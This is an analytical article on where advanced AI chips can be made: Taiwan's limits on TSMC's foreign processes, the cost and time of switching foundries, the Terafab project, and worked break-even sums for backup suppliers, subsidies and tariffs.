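Taiwan limits which processes TSMC can use abroad. A revised law lets the authorities attach conditions to companies' investments abroad. When parliament passed the law in 2025, the premier said the government wanted to keep TSMC's foreign fabs at least one generation behind its best process, a rule known as N-1, according to heise online's *Now official*. In December 2025, a deputy science minister, Faa-Jeng Lin, told legislators that the government now required a gap of two generations, or N-2, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* treats the stricter rule as a proposal and points out that its effect depends on how officials count generations.

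The second Arizona fab would comply with a strict N-2 rule only if A16 counts as a separate generation from N2. TSMC treats A16 as part of the N2 family and won't start volume production of A14 until 2028, so by its count N3 will be only one generation behind when Arizona starts making it in 2027. Counting A16 separately would put N3 two generations behind. Lin's own example was looser, since it would let TSMC take its 1.6nm-class process abroad once it had a 1.4nm-class one. TSMC has kept its 2027 date, so it probably expects officials to approve.

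TSMC will probably keep its newest process in Taiwan because, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), a new node requires close work with research and development. A buyer that always wants the newest process, as AMD does for the N2 dies in its MI455X, will therefore depend on Taiwan for at least the first few years of each node.

### Why a chip can't simply move

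Moving a chip from TSMC's N4 lines in Taiwan to its N4 line in Arizona is fairly easy because the customer can keep its layout, though it still has to test chips from the new line. AMD has done this testing for its fifth-generation EPYC server processors and plans to make the sixth generation on N2 in Arizona.

Moving to Samsung or Intel takes much longer, because engineers have to redo the layout for a different process. The table gives a rough schedule for an accelerator, assuming the other foundry has spare capacity and the first chips need one round of corrections.

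| Step | Assumed time |
| --- | --- |
| New layout and checks | 9 months |
| First wafers | 4 months |
| Testing | 3 months |
| Corrected wafers | 4 months |
| Production dies, packaging and shipping | 4 months |
| Total | 24 months |

A foundry without spare capacity has to build more. Wei said in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. In July he estimated that the whole process, from learning a new technology with test chips to volume production, takes about five years (TSMC). Wei has an interest in making a switch sound difficult, but even two years is too long for a company that starts looking for another foundry after the fabs in Taiwan have stopped.

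Some companies have paid for versions of the same chip at two foundries from the start. In 2015 Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9 processor for its iPhones. The foundries' processes differed, so the two dies were different sizes. Apple went back to TSMC alone for the next generation. Tesla planned something similar for its AI5 chip, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the two foundries' versions would differ slightly but should run the same software.

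A second layout is easier to justify for a chip that sells in large numbers. If the layout costs $250 million, it adds about $3,100 to the cost of each chip in a run of 80,000, the size of OpenAI's next step with Jalapeño. It adds about $31 per chip in a run of 8 million.

### What Intel, Samsung and Rapidus can offer

Intel's main contribution to AI accelerators so far is packaging. Amazon and Google are adopting its EMIB technology for Trainium and TPU chips, but TSMC still makes the compute dies.

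EMIB's reported yield of about 90% may be good enough. Suppose a package contains $8,000 of dies and memory, all of which are lost if the package fails. At a 90% yield, each working package uses about $8,900 of parts, compared with about $8,200 at 98%. A buyer that can't get CoWoS would gladly pay the extra $700.

Intel also has a packaging plant in New Mexico. In principle, a company could have TSMC make N4 dies in Arizona and Intel package them in New Mexico, so that no part of the chip passed through Taiwan. The chip would still need HBM, most of which comes from South Korea, and a package designed for EMIB.

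Samsung can make compute dies in addition to memory. Besides its work on Nvidia's Groq 3 chips, it has a $16.5 billion contract that runs to 2033. The contract was disclosed in July 2025, and Musk said it was for Tesla's AI6 chip. It is large for Samsung's foundry business but equals about a third of TSMC's revenue in one quarter. Tesla's chips are mainly for cars and robots, so they don't prove that Samsung can make the biggest data-centre dies at a competitive yield, and Samsung doesn't publish its yields.

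Samsung and OpenAI disclosed a partnership in September 2026. The partnership would make OpenAI less dependent on TSMC only if Samsung made logic dies for OpenAI. Samsung probably already supplies Jalapeño's HBM, and more memory wouldn't replace a compute die from TSMC.

Rapidus is further behind because of its trouble with SRAM cells, so TSMC's second fab in Japan looks like a safer choice for a buyer that wants Japanese wafers soon. But that fab wouldn't protect the buyer against a failure at TSMC itself.

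TSMC is sold out at the moment, so a chip from Samsung or a package from Intel adds to what a buyer can get from TSMC. This gives buyers a reason to use these companies even if they never expect an interruption in TSMC's supply.

### Terafab

Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build their own chip complex, called Terafab, in Grimes County, Texas. *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab* (Zhang, 2026) puts the cost of the first phase at more than $16.8 billion. Intel joined the project in April 2026 and is expected to contribute expertise in design, manufacturing and packaging. SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework and still have to negotiate specific projects, timelines and spending.

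In October TSMC confirmed that it was also in talks. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that Wei was evaluating a collaboration but, according to Zhang, set the condition that "the fab has to be run by TSMC." A week earlier, Musk had said that his companies would build and operate Terafab and that TSMC might sublease part of it.

A sublease could satisfy both if TSMC ran its section as an ordinary TSMC fab. Buyers would then get another TSMC site in the United States, but no new foundry. If Musk's companies and Intel ran the rest, Terafab could eventually become an independent supplier, but it would face all the difficulties of a newcomer. TSMC would probably want to keep its process secrets from Intel's engineers, which could make sharing a building harder.

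### What a backup is worth

The value of a backup supplier depends on how likely an interruption is, how much it would cost and how much of that cost the backup would prevent. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on chips and places 20% of its orders, or $2 billion, with another foundry that charges 10% more. The premium costs $200 million a year. If the backup would prevent $5 billion of losses in an interruption, it pays off when the yearly chance of one is above 4%:

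$200 million ÷ $5 billion = 4%

The other rows change one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Extra cost per year | Break-even yearly chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% premium, $5 billion of avoidable losses | $200 million | 4% |
| 20% premium | $400 million | 8% |
| $250 million second layout, spread over four years | $263 million | 5.3% |
| Backup chips do 20% less work each | $750 million | 15% |
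| $3 billion of avoidable losses | $200 million | 6.7% |
| TSMC's Arizona fabs, 2% premium | $40 million | 0.8% |

The $5 billion is a generous estimate of the losses a backup would prevent. In a halt lasting a year, the backup would deliver about $2 billion worth of chips, so each dollar of chips would have to prevent $2.50 of losses. In a six-month halt, each dollar would have to prevent $5. That is possible when chips are very scarce, or if the foundry can make more than the buyer normally orders, but a company with a large stock of installed chips might lose much less.

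At the 2% yearly chance used earlier as an example, only the Arizona option pays off. At 5%, the basic version of the second foundry also pays off, unless its chips are noticeably worse. TSMC's own fabs abroad are therefore the cheaper insurance for a buyer worried mainly about Taiwan, as long as the packaging is also done outside Taiwan. A second foundry is easier to justify when it also gives the buyer more chips or helps it get a better price from TSMC.

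### Why companies buy too little insurance

Suppose the backup would save the company $5 billion and save its customers and the rest of the economy another $15 billion. Society's break-even chance is then 1%, while the company's is still 4%. If the true chance is 2%, the backup is worth its cost to society, but the company won't pay for it because it counts only its own losses.

Competition can make a chip buyer more or less willing to pay extra for a backup supplier. A company that pays the premium has higher costs every year than rivals that don't, and if it went without a backup, an interruption would leave those rivals short of chips too. But a company with a backup could win customers from them during an interruption, which makes the backup worth more. Managers who expect to be judged on this year's costs may still give that possibility little weight.

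The cost of helping a new foundry improve its process is probably a stronger reason for underinvestment. The first big accelerator customer would pay for poor yields while the foundry's engineers removed defects, and later customers would benefit from the improved process without paying for that work. Each buyer therefore does better by waiting for another to go first.

### Subsidies, tariffs and government stakes

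Governments can pay part of this cost. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants for Arizona. The tax credit for chip factories could be worth much more. Congress raised it from 25% to 35% in 2025 and limited it to projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab less than four weeks before that deadline, although strong demand could also explain the timing.

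In the earlier example, a newcomer with a $25 billion fab can charge only $13,000 per wafer for accelerator dies. If the credit covered the whole investment, it would save the newcomer $8.75 billion and cut the cost per wafer in a full fab from about $13,300 to $10,400, so the newcomer would make a profit. In a half-full fab, the cost would fall from about $21,700 to $15,800, and the newcomer would still lose money on every wafer. A subsidy for building fabs therefore works only if customers also place orders.

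The January 2026 trade deal between the United States and Taiwan let companies that build American fabs import some chips tariff-free, in amounts tied to the capacity they build. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits this deal for TSMC's July announcement, which brought the planned total to 12 chip and packaging plants. TSMC said the main reason was demand from its American customers and that the schedule would depend on the market. Both explanations may be right, because the threat of tariffs gives those customers a reason to ask for American-made chips.

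In August 2025 the United States also took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants into shares. The stake gives the government a reason to help Intel find customers, but it can't improve Intel's yields. Japan has given Rapidus more than ¥1.7 trillion in support. Germany is paying about half the cost of a TSMC plant there that will help European carmakers but not AI companies.

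These policies have only partly changed TSMC's plans. According to 张, the company is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. New plants also compete for scarce EUV machines. Until ASML can make enough of them, each machine sent to Arizona will probably mean one fewer for Taiwan, so subsidies will change where chips are made more than how many are made.
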